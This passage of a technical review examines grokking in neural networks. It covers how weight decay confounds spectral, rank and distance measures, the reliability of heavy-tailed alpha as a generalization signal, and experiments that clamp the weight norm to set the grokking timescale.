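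Other architectures gave mixed results. The pattern was clear in a simple recurrent network and in a transformer's feedforward layers. In the transformer's attention layers, and in GRUs and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember), all the singular values rose above zero. The pattern did appear in a GRU with four layers instead of two, but the deeper network did worse on unseen data. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch restored its performance but made the pattern fade. Low-rank updates therefore went with worse generalization in this network. This does not show that low rank was harmful, because Galanti and colleagues found that these changes to the learning rate and batch size raise rank anyway.

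*InRank* also proposes a training algorithm, called InRank, which the researchers applied to the feedforward layers of GPT-2 models learning from Wikipedia text. The algorithm freezes the initial weights and trains a correction that starts at rank 2 and gains rank whenever its current directions capture too little of the spectrum. Most of the growth in rank came within the first 5% of training. In a version that needs less computation, the researchers fixed the rank after the first of 100 passes through the data. The smallest model then had an average rank of 254 out of a possible 768, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 19.6, against 19.3 for ordinary training. Two larger models did slightly better than their full-rank counterparts. The algorithm can only add rank, so it could not have shown a decrease, but the early levelling-off suggests that rank grows while a network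 does most of its fitting. In a grokking run, that would be long before the network generalizes.

### How far weight decay moves a network

Weight decay alone increases the distance from initialization, and the shrinkage formula gives the amount. With no gradient, a network that starts at norm w₀ has moved after t steps by

w₀ [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ].

At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, weight decay alone moves a network of norm 50 a distance of 25 from its initialization in 693 steps and 45 in about 2,300. The distance then levels off at 50 as the weights approach zero. Its curve over time would look much like that of a network that learns quickly and then converges.

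Without weight decay, a classifier that has fit its training set can also move through weight space just by scaling up its weights. If scaling alone raises the weight norm from 50 to 75, the weights have moved a distance of 25. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes weight decay as pulling the weights back along this direction.

One remedy is to split the distance into a change of size and a change of direction. If the norm goes from r₀ to r and the weight vector turns by an angle θ, then

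distance² = (r − r₀)² + 2 r r₀ (1 − cos θ).

The first term measures the change in norm, and the second measures the change in direction. A weight vector with an initial norm of 50 ends up at a distance of 25 from initialization if its norm halves without any rotation, or if it rotates by 29° at constant norm.

The angle still depends on decay. Suppose gradient updates add a learned part of norm 20, perpendicular to the initial weights. The table compares this network with decay, the same network without decay, and a network that only decays.

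| Case | Norm | Distance | Angle | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay only, half the initial weights left | 25 | 25 | 0° | 0 |
| Learning, no decay | 53.9 | 20 | 22° | 20 |
| Learning, a tenth of the initial weights left | 20.6 | 49.2 | 76° | 20 |

The last two networks have learned the same thing, but decay more than doubles the distance and more than triples the angle. As with rank, subtracting a decay-only baseline, (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times the initial weights, avoids this. The baseline can be computed from just the initial weights and two known settings. The difference is the sum of all the gradient-driven steps, each reduced by the decay that came after it.

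### A nearly straight path

The same confound affects the shape of the weights' path. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with the same learning rate and decay coefficient as in the calculation above. Every 100 steps, Xu recorded the accumulated update of each attention matrix, then measured how much of its variation over time lay along a single direction. In the runs that grokked, that direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation. Xu concludes that learning during grokking is essentially one-dimensional.

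Weight decay alone would give a share of 100%, because it moves the weights in a straight line towards zero. Xu compared the result with a random walk, which is too weak a baseline because it has no such pull. Decay can't fully explain the result, since the share was also moderately high in the arithmetic runs without it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* examines two other tasks. In Dyck, the network predicts how deeply brackets are nested at each point in a sequence. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Decay appears to have a large effect in these tasks, where the share was 70–90% with it and 15–30% without it.

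The timing is also inconsistent. On SCAN, the share kept rising through grokking. On Dyck, it peaked at step 600 in one run, 2,300 steps before grokking by the paper's count, and then fell. That lead depends on a strict definition of grokking, which requires three consecutive measurements of at least 98% test accuracy. Elsewhere the paper uses a 95% threshold, and by that definition the run with the same random seed grokked at step 600.

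### The spectrum of recent updates

Xu's other method looks only at recent movement, rather than comparing the weights with their starting point. It takes the last few updates (the differences between successive checkpoints), flattens each into a row, and stacks the rows into a matrix X. The dot products between all pairs of rows form a much smaller matrix, the Gram matrix XXᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X. For ten updates of 131,072 attention weights, the Gram matrix is 10 × 10. If all the updates point the same way, only its first eigenvalue is nonzero.

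Xu tracks the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, σ₂² − σ₃², because, by the Davis-Kahan theorem, a direction is stable under small disturbances only if its eigenvalue is well separated from the others. When the gap closes, the second and third directions of movement can easily mix.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) compares 12 grokking runs with 24 controls. Models grokked on four of the six arithmetic operations, with three seeds each. In all 12 runs, the gap peaked during memorization and had fallen 15- to 110-fold by the time of grokking.

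| Operations | Decay coefficient | Runs in which the gap fell |
|---|---|---|
| Four that grok with decay | 1 | 12 of 12 |
| The same four | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Two that do not grok | 1 | 1 of 6 |
| The same two | 0 | 0 of 6 |

The gap closed in all 12 runs that grokked and in 1 of the 24 controls. But 18 of the controls had no weight decay, so they cannot show whether the gap responds to grokking or to decay. The other six had decay and still did not grok. The gap stayed open in five of them, which is evidence that decay alone does not close it. However, these six runs cover only two operations, both harder than the other four. The difference might therefore come from the task, because a network that still fits its training examples poorly will keep receiving large and varied gradients.

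Xu's papers also disagree about the one exception, at step 41,700. The table places it among the runs with decay that did not grok, which would make it a false alarm. But Xu's earlier paper describes it as a run without decay that grokked late, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics* identifies the operation as a² + b². If the earlier paper is right, all six informative controls kept their gap, and the exception is the most valuable run because its gap closed in a network that generalized without weight decay. The average declines do not settle which account is right. The average for the six informative controls is 1.5-fold, which is too small if any one of them fell 15-fold.

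### Smaller updates or a different spectrum?

The gap is a difference between squared singular values, so it scales with the square of the update size. If every update became four to ten times smaller but kept its direction, the gap would shrink by roughly as much as Xu observed (15- to 110-fold). The gap may therefore have fallen mainly because the weights were changing more slowly.

An experiment in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) illustrates this concern. It trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on addition modulo 71, using squared error. In one run that grokked, the second eigenvalue fell from 0.54 to 0.0059 between epochs 100 and 175, and the third from 0.020 to 0.00014. The gap between them shrank about 90-fold, as if the two directions were merging, but their ratio rose from 27 to 43, as if they were separating. In the matching run without decay,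 which never generalized, even the largest eigenvalue dropped below 0.001 by epoch 300, so the gap must have almost vanished there too.

For this network, Xu instead used an alarm that goes off when the ratio rises quickly. When the hidden units squared their inputs, the alarm went off in all 15 runs that grokked and in none of the 15 without decay, but it came about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%. Networks with ReLU units also grokked, but the alarm never went off, so it is not a general marker of grokking. With 20 or 30 updates in the window there were no false alarms, but with 5 or 10 the alarm went off in all three of the controls Xu tested.

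In the transformers, Xu measured how far the strongest directions of movement stood out from the next one before grokking, and found a ratio of about 1.4 in runs with weight decay and 2.8 in runs without it. Xu argues that pure memorization produces closely aligned updates, while building a general solution spreads them over more directions. But the two groups again differ in weight decay, so the difference in ratio could equally be an effect of the decay itself.

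On Dyck and SCAN, the original gap fell 4.5- to 50-fold in six runs that grokked. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports no false positives among six controls, but it means only that no control grokked. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* acknowledges that the gap also shrank in the controls, though gradually rather than around a particular step. All six controls lacked weight decay. The windows were also very short, with three updates for Dyck and five for SCAN.

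All the Gram-matrix results come from one author, Yongzhong Xu, and three of the papers appear to use the same 12 arithmetic runs that grokked. There seems to be no independent replication. A useful replication would include many networks that fit the same task with the same weight decay but fail to generalize, and would report a scale-free ratio alongside the gap.

### A gap that opens after generalization

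Xu also measured gaps within the weight matrices themselves. On Dyck, the bracket task, one such gap opened mostly after grokking, and SCAN shows the same pattern. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* gives the ratio of the two largest singular values of the query matrix in each run.

| Task | Step of grokking | Ratio at grokking | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, three runs | 600–1,400 | 1.09–1.19 | 1,756–3,187 |
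| SCAN, three runs | 2,500–4,000 | 1.02–1.11 | 6.3–12.4 |

In the controls without decay, the ratio stayed below 1.2.

Continued weight decay can explain the late opening. In one Dyck run, the second singular value fell from about 1.36 to below 0.001 by step 20,000. At that run's settings, decay alone would shrink an unused direction by this much in about 7,200 steps. The SCAN networks' learning rate was ten times lower, so decay was ten times slower, which may be why their ratios ended so much smaller.

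The order was different in modular arithmetic. In a representative addition run, Xu found that the two largest singular values of the query matrix were nearly equal at step 1,700, but one was clearly larger by step 2,800, about 300 steps before grokking. The gap between them therefore changed shortly before generalization in this task and long after it in two others, so its timing in a new task would be hard to predict.

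## Heavy-tailed spectra as a sign of generalization

Heavy-tailed self-regularization, the theory that grew out of *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses the shape of the whole upper end of the spectrum, not just the gap between the two largest singular values. According to the theory, the layers of a good network develop a heavy tail, a long run of large values with no clear boundary between them and the rest. The exponent alpha measures how heavy this tail is. Supporters of the theory use alpha to judge, without test data, whether a network generalizes, and two studies have applied it to grokking.

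### From random noise to a heavy tail

The theory is about the squared singular values of a weight matrix W, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) treat a trained matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. As the signal grows, the spectrum passes through what they call "5+1" phases; the extra one is a degenerate case.

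| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size in MiniAlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko-Pastur law | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues edge past the top of the random range | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | A few eigenvalues stand well clear of the random ones | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The top of the random range blurs into a tail | Between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed random matrices fit better than the Marchenko-Pastur law | 2 |
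| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | – |

They found the third phase in LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998. In one of its layers, the random range ended near 3.5 and a few eigenvalues were as high as 25. In a layer of AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, a power law with an alpha of about 2.25 fitted well, but no version of the random law did.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Martin and Mahoney varied only the batch size, from 500 down to 2, and examined the first fully connected layer. Smaller batches moved the spectrum through the five main phases in order, lowered the stable rank and generally raised test accuracy. They concluded that networks trained with small batches generalize better because they pick up finer correlations in the data.

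A simpler explanation, though, is that the large-batch networks looked random because their weights had not moved far from initialization. Each network trained for up to 100 passes through the data, and one pass takes 250 times as many steps with a batch of 2 as with a batch of 500. The large-batch networks also had lower training accuracy, which suggests they trained too little. And Galanti and colleagues found that small batches lower rank with only a marginal effect on test performance, so the change in the spectrum may not be what improved accuracy.

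### Estimating alpha

A power law says that the density of eigenvalues above some cutoff c falls in proportion to λ^(−α). A smaller alpha means a slower fall and therefore a heavier tail. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the density is

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/c) (λ/c)^(−α).

If n eigenvalues lie at or above the cutoff, the logarithm of their joint probability is n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λᵢ/c), plus terms that do not involve alpha. Setting its derivative to zero gives the usual estimate,

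α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/c).

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 with a cutoff of 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their sum is 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96. Without the largest eigenvalue, the sum is 2.08 and alpha is 1 + 3/2.08 ≈ 2.44. Raising the cutoff to 2, which removes the smallest eigenvalue instead, also gives 2.44. Either change moves the estimate from below 2, which indicates overfitting according to the theory, to above 2.

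Real layers have longer tails, but the uncertainty in α shrinks slowly as the tail gets longer. If the n eigenvalues in the tail were independent draws, the standard error would be about (α − 1)/√n, or 0.2 for n = 25 and α = 2. When the tail is short, the estimate also depends on the exact formula. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hill estimator, which leaves the eigenvalue at the cutoff out of the count. For the four eigenvalues above, it gives 1.72.

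Most studies compute alpha with WeightWatcher, a program written by Martin. It picks the cutoff that minimizes the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the actual eigenvalues and the fitted power law. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, warn that alpha is very sensitive to the cutoff, and that a cutoff set too high shortens the tail and inflates alpha.

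Rescaling the matrix doesn't change alpha as long as the cutoff scales with it, because the formula uses only ratios. Weight decay can still change alpha indirectly, as it can with effective rank.

Prakash and Martin interpret layers with an alpha above 5 or 6 as nearly random. They consider values between 2 and that threshold typical of layers that generalize, 2 ideal, and values below 2 a sign of overfitting. Others use different thresholds. For example, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats layers with an alpha above 4 as undertrained. The lower threshold is also somewhat uncertain, because almost all the layers that Martin and Mahoney fitted in established image classifiers had values between 1.5 and 3.5, a range that extends below 2.

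### A late collapse in an image classifier

In a 2025 experiment, Prakash and Martin used the MNIST set-up from *Omnigrok* (a three-layer network, 1,000 images and squared error), but trained without weight decay and for far longer, ten million steps. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units, and the initial weights were eight times the standard size. The optimizer was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 200.

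The network fit its training images after 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Test accuracy rose later, peaked near step one million, and then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this collapse "anti-grokking". Unlike the "ungrokking" of Varma and colleagues, it happened with no change to the training data.

| Alpha | Before grokking (step 100,000) | Peak test accuracy (step 1,000,000) | After the collapse (step 10,000,000) |
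|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Alpha fell towards 2 as the network grokked and below 2 when it collapsed. The simple formula for alpha cannot give a value below 1, so the 0.9 presumably comes from a version of the fit that also caps the tail at the largest eigenvalue. At peak accuracy, the average alpha was 2.9, above the supposed ideal of 2, although the second layer was closer to it.

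Training used no weight decay, so decay cannot have caused the fall in alpha, which makes this result more interesting than many of the rank measurements. But the fall may only reflect how long the network had been training. Alpha had to cross 2 at some point as it declined from 4 to 1, and three readings a factor of ten apart in time give little evidence about whether it crossed when generalization started to fail. The two papers also disagree about the order. In 2025, Prakash and Martin reported that alpha dropped below 2 before the collapse and kept falling through it, which would make the drop an early warning. Their follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, places the drop just after the large fall in test accuracy and treats alpha as a secondary signal.

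Repeating the run with random labels would be a stronger test. If alpha still fell to 2 and then lower, it would be tracking training time or weight growth rather than generalization.

### The other statistics on the same runs

Prakash and Martin compared alpha with four other statistics. In the run without weight decay, the weight norm rose throughout, so the direction of change could not distinguish grokking from collapse. The size of the norm may be more useful, since in a further run with rescaled initial weights, described in the follow-up, it averaged 16.8 while the model generalized well and 27.6 during the collapse.

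Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, also rose through all three periods, apart from a slight dip around peak test accuracy. The same dip appeared in a run with weight decay, where accuracy did not collapse. Weight entropy, a measure of how the sizes of the weights are spread, fell sharply during the collapse. Earlier work had proposed a sharp fall as a sign of generalization, so it would have wrongly indicated generalization on this run. The last statistic measures how much the network's outputs change when a tenth of its weights are set to zero. It stayed low during the collapse, as if the network were still generalizing.

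In the run with weight decay (coefficient 0.01), alpha settled near 2 while test accuracy stayed close to its peak. Prakash and Martin treat this as evidence that alpha tracks generalization. But by then, decay had also removed the random background. At these settings, it would shrink the initial weights to less than 1% of their original size after a million steps, so the spectrum would come almost entirely from gradient updates. Comparing the two runs therefore cannot separate alpha's link to generalization from its link to weight decay.

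### Correlation traps

The follow-up relies mainly on a different test. WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern but keeps every value. The spectrum of the shuffled matrix should then fit the Marchenko-Pastur law. An eigenvalue that still lies far above the range predicted by the law is called a correlation trap.

Despite the name, a single oversized weight can cause a trap. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* proves that this happens in a large M × N matrix when the magnitude of one entry exceeds σ(√M + √N), where σ is the standard deviation of the other entries. The first layer of the MNIST network is 200 × 784 and starts with a σ of about 0.165, so the threshold is about 7. After the collapse, one of its weights had reached −14.8.

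According to the follow-up, in the run without weight decay, the first layer went from no traps at peak test accuracy to an average of 7.5 after the collapse, and the second layer went from none to one. The 2025 paper's table lists one trap per layer at peak accuracy for what appears to be the same experiment, although its text describes both layers as free of traps until the collapse.

Traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, two in the first layer and one in the second. The second layer ended with one trap in both runs, although test accuracy fell sharply in one and hardly at all in the other. A trap may be a warning, but a trap alone does not show that generalization has collapsed.

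Prakash and Martin believe that the traps reflect overfitting to particular training examples. As evidence, they plotted the input pattern that the first layer responds to most strongly. It looked like noise before grokking, like a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and like a handwritten 8 after the collapse.

The optimizer could also have produced the oversized weights, which squared error does not require. AdamW can keep moving a weight by nearly the full learning rate at each step even when its gradients are tiny, until they become small enough for ε to matter. At 0.0005 per step in a constant direction, a weight would move 14.8 in about 30,000 steps, a small fraction of the run. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent would help separate the two explanations, as would shrinking the largest weights after the collapse and checking whether test accuracy recovers.

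### Alpha moves the other way in modular addition

The follow-up also trained the standard one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for much longer than usual. Test accuracy again rose and then fell, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The table gives each period's averages over the network's eight weight matrices.

| | Before grokking | Good generalization | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
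| Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Mean alpha | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Matrices with alpha below 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The average of 2.02 agrees closely with the theory, but the other alpha results are harder to reconcile with it. Alpha rose during the collapse, whereas in the MNIST network it fell, and it ended so close to its value before grokking that it could not be used to tell a network that had yet to generalize from one that had stopped generalizing. The theory treats an alpha below 2 as a sign of overfitting, which would make the network most overfit when it generalized best, at 97% test accuracy. Half of the matrices were below 2 at that point, and none were after the collapse.

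Prakash and Martin reply that this network is strongly overfit in every period, and they call its successful solution "rule-based memorization". They also caution that traps distort the fit, so the values after the collapse may be unreliable. Both points could be right, but they weaken alpha as a test of generalization. If a network that answers 97% of unseen questions correctly counts as overfit, an alpha below 2 no longer predicts poor test accuracy. The rule for detecting a collapse has also changed, from alpha falling below 2 to alpha moving away from 2 in either direction.

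The network also seems to have kept much of its general method. Its embedding favoured the same three frequencies before grokking, at peak accuracy and after the collapse. In the checkpoints that the paper analyzes in detail, these frequencies made up 28%, 89% and 12% of the embedding's total power. The largest eigenvalues of the attention heads' keys grew from about 1–2 to 94–124. This looks more like a working solution overwhelmed by other growth than a return to the original memorization. The collapse was also only partial, since the paper's summary describes test accuracy as falling back to chance, but it was still about 50% on ten digits and 68% on a task with 113 possible answers.

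### Matrix shape and the quality of the fit

Alpha depends partly on the shape of the matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that a random matrix with very unequal sides has a narrower spectrum than a square one. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a random 512 × 100 matrix run from about 0.31 to 2.08, while those of a square matrix run from nearly 0 to 4. The narrower spectrum gives a higher alpha, so a well-trained 512 × 100 layer can look undertrained.

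To correct for this, they cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions, pool the blocks' eigenvalues, and fit alpha to the pooled set. They tested the correction by using alpha to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed, the correction lowered perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4. This supports using the corrected alpha to compare layers, but it does not test the boundary at 2.

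A layer keeps its shape during training, so this bias cannot explain why alpha fell in the MNIST network. But it can shift alpha's starting value, and so when alpha crosses 2. The network's first layer is 200 × 784 and its second is square, which may partly explain why alpha was higher in the first layer until the collapse. Prakash and Martin accept that the upper boundary depends on matrix shape but regard the lower one as fixed.

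Researchers also disagree about whether the tails follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney compared several distributions on established image classifiers and found that a power law, with or without an exponential cutoff, always fitted best. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) found that power laws typically describe the eigenvalues poorly. If this is right, alpha still roughly measures how steeply the tail falls, but there is less reason to treat 2 as a special value.

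### Heavy tails without better generalization

Heavy tails sometimes accompany useful learning. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), networks learned artificial tasks whose answers depended on a few directions in the input. Some ended with a spectrum that had barely changed, some with a single spike and some with a heavy tail. The heavy-tailed networks generalized best, and the large singular directions of their weights lined up with the input directions that determined the answers.

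But a heavy tail can have other causes. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) distinguishes two possible sources: extreme individual weights and strong correlations between weights. It shows that randomness in the optimizer can produce the extreme weights, but leaves open how they affect the spectrum. WeightWatcher's shuffling test is meant to detect the same kind of extreme weight.

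Heavy tails can form even without the randomness of minibatch sampling. In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) trained two-layer networks with Adam on the whole training set at every step. Large learning rates first produced one outlying eigenvalue and later a heavy tail. Test error did not fall steadily as the tails became heavier, and the heaviest-tailed networks were not consistently the best.

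The outlier comes from Adam's first step, which moves every weight by about the learning rate η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the gradient is close to rank one, the step is too, and for an h × d matrix the step's only large singular value is about η√(hd). For a 750 × 500 matrix and η = 0.3, this value is 184, while the top singular value of the random initial weights is about 50. At η = 0.001, a typical value in grokking experiments, it is 0.6. A single large step therefore cannot explain the tails that Prakash and Martin found, although many small steps might together have a similar effect.

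Some of the theory's developers now argue that a tail can be too heavy. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, 2026) derives a score from the weights of a network's last layer. A lower score should mean a better network. For a family of heavy-tailed spectra, the score is lowest at an intermediate heaviness. In image classifiers, distance from this optimum tracked underfitting and overfitting.

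When the regularization strength is set to its best value, the score depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This ratio has a minimum of 1, reached when all the eigenvalues are equal. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, it is 3.75/2.83 ≈ 1.33. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly and has the smallest last layer that allows this. It gives some statistical support for using the spectrum to judge a network, but none for the idea that heavier tails are always better.

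### When better networks have a higher alpha

The relationship between alpha and accuracy can reverse depending on which networks are compared. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image classifiers, which the contest's organizers had grouped by depth. Networks within a group differed only in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay, and the more accurate ones had a lower average alpha. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups trained on photographs of house numbers, the more accurate networks had a higher alpha. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

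They then used a combined measure, AlphaHat, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, and the reversal disappeared. *SETOL* (2025), a later theoretical treatment, recommends the plain average for comparing versions of a single model that differ only in regularization, but says alpha also works well across transformers.

AlphaHat, however, depends on the scale of the weights. As Mason-Williams and colleagues point out, multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by b and dividing the next by b leaves every output unchanged. The largest eigenvalue rises by a factor of b² in the first layer and falls by the same factor in the second. AlphaHat, summed over the two layers, changes by 2 ln b times the difference between their alphas. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different AlphaHat values.

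Simpson's paradox is less of a problem for grokking, because a single network has the same depth throughout training. But because of the paradox, a value of 2 may mean different things in different architectures.

### Changing alpha without changing accuracy

Mason-Williams and colleagues provide the most direct outside test. They trained 100 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. The average test accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then reset one layer at a time, either to its initial weights or to new random ones. Many networks kept their accuracy when a middle layer was reset to its initial weights, even though the layer's alpha moved far above 6. Others lost much of their accuracy when a layer received new random weights, even though that layer's alpha stayed around 5. They found the same lack of connection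 between alpha and accuracy in larger image classifiers and in language models.

A defender of the theory could partly answer this by arguing that if a layer can return to its initial weights without harm, its training contributed little, so a high alpha correctly identifies it as untrained. An alpha of 5 is also close to what Prakash and Martin consider nearly random, so the damaged networks are a clear failure only for those who accept any alpha up to 6. But alpha would then measure how much a layer has changed, and a network can generalize well even when several of its layers have hardly changed.

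A second experiment is harder to rebut. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every layer singular values with a chosen alpha and kept them fixed throughout training, so the network could learn only by rotating its singular directions. They tried alphas of 2–6, 10–12 and 18–20, and concluded that networks can generalize well whatever their alpha. Fixing the singular values also fixes each matrix's norm, stable rank and effective rank, so these networks learned while every statistic that depends only on the singular values stayed constant.

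Those runs did not involve grokking, and alpha might still change reliably when a network groks, even if generalization does not require it to. The evidence for such a change comes from two papers by the same two researchers, one of whom wrote the software that computes alpha. Holding the spectrum fixed in a network that would otherwise grok would show whether the delay in generalization depends on alpha.

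## Experiments that control the norm directly

Researchers have held the weight norm fixed in networks that would otherwise grok, a kind of experiment that is still missing for alpha. They could not tell from recorded curves whether the norm influences generalization. If an experimenter sets the norm and leaves the data, initial weights and optimizer unchanged, any change in grokking time must come from the norm or from something the norm directly alters.

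### Clamping the norm

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports the most detailed of these experiments. Truong and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on addition modulo 59, usually with 40% of the pairs as training data and a weight decay coefficient of 1. When they did not control the norm, its value at grokking hardly varied, staying between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the table. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) was about 1%. With a decay coefficient of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed at about 49.

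This looks like a threshold. To test whether it is, they clamped the norm by multiplying all the weight matrices by a common factor after every optimizer step. The factor restored the total norm to a fixed multiple of 54.6, its "critical" value in free runs. Clamped and free runs with the same seed had the same initial weights and training pairs. The table gives the median number of steps to grok over 16 seeds.

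| Held norm (multiple of critical) | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at all four norms, so grokking does not require a norm near 55. But they took much longer at higher norms. At the lowest learning rate, a norm 1.53 times as large made the median time 19 times as long.

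Truong and colleagues describe the delay as exponential, with grokking time proportional to e^(αρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the critical norm. (This α is unrelated to the heavy-tail exponent.) Under this formula, each increase of 0.15 in ρ should multiply the time by the same factor. At a learning rate of 0.001, the factors are 2.7, 3.3 and 2.1. The first two are roughly consistent with α ≈ 7.3, but extending that fit to ρ = 1.30 gives about 40,000 steps, well above the measured 27,925.

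The fit is worse at high learning rates. At 0.008, the factors are 2.1, 6.4 and 2.1. Truong and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 at every learning rate for the three lower norms, but fitting the medians in the table gives 0.998, 0.996, 0.983 and 0.945. Three points are also too few to establish an exponential. A finer sweep at one learning rate provides better evidence, with nine norms between 0.85 and 1.25 times the critical value giving α = 7.6 and an R² of 0.994.

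For addition modulo 41, 53, 59 and 71, the fitted exponents were 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1, which they treat as one shared exponent of about 7.5. The decline as the modulus grows may be real, because *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author, gives a slope for addition modulo 97 that works out to about 6.2 in the same units. The norm also has a lower limit. For addition modulo 31, a network held at 0.85 times its critical norm memorized but did not grok within the available steps.

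### Is it the norm or the clamp?

Rescaling the weights thousands of times might itself disturb training. Truong tested this by training a network without a clamp to step 800, after it had memorized but before it grokked, then continuing from that state in four ways. For addition modulo 59, networks clamped at their step-800 norm took a median of 7,200 further steps to grok. With the clamp set 15% higher, they took 24,162. Both groups underwent the same repeated rescaling, so the difference must come from the norm's value. Setting the clamp at the step-800 norm divided by 1.15 cut the time to 1,525 steps. Networks without a clamp, whose norm could fall, took 4,225.

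A single rescaling has little effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, and then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. The effect of starting from a low norm faded in the same way. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect from cutting a transformer's weights once by 10%, although its three runs could rule out only changes of about 30% or more.

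The clamp's effect is harder to separate from that of regularization. Truong and colleagues trained networks without the clamp, using weight decay coefficients from 1 to 8, and plotted grokking time against the norm at grokking. Runs clamped at low norms fell on the same curve, so they cannot be distinguished from runs with stronger weight decay. Runs clamped at high norms lay outside the range that the unclamped runs reached, and Truong and colleagues conclude that no weight decay setting can reproduce them.

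That conclusion goes too far, because the sweep left out coefficients below 1. With a coefficient of 0.3, their free runs grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at 1.15. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, those runs would have taken about 13,000 steps, which also matches the clamp. High clamps may therefore resemble weaker weight decay, just as low clamps resemble stronger decay. Truong and colleagues found both resemblances in sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on a few bits of a longer string.

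Weight decay has almost no effect in a clamped run. At the lowest learning rate, it multiplies every matrix by 0.999 per step, and the clamp then scales them all back up, so the only net effect is a gradient step about 0.1% larger. The clamped networks therefore generalized with a constant norm and practically no decay, which is further evidence that generalization requires neither a falling norm nor decay itself.

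### Larger weights give larger logits

Scaling up the weights also scales up the logits (the network's raw scores). To separate the weight norm from the scale of the logits, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. A higher temperature makes the network less confident without changing its weight norm.

For addition modulo 59, raising the fixed weight norm by 15% increased the median grokking time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. With the norm still high, a temperature of 1.7 reduced the median grokking time to 3,450 steps. The time to memorize barely changed, so the temperature was not simply speeding up all of training. The temperature that restored the original logit size removed 83% of the added delay, and 89% for addition modulo 97. On a logarithmic scale, which suits an exponential delay better, those shares are about 72% and 81%. Most of the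 norm's effect under cross-entropy therefore seems to come from the size of the logits.

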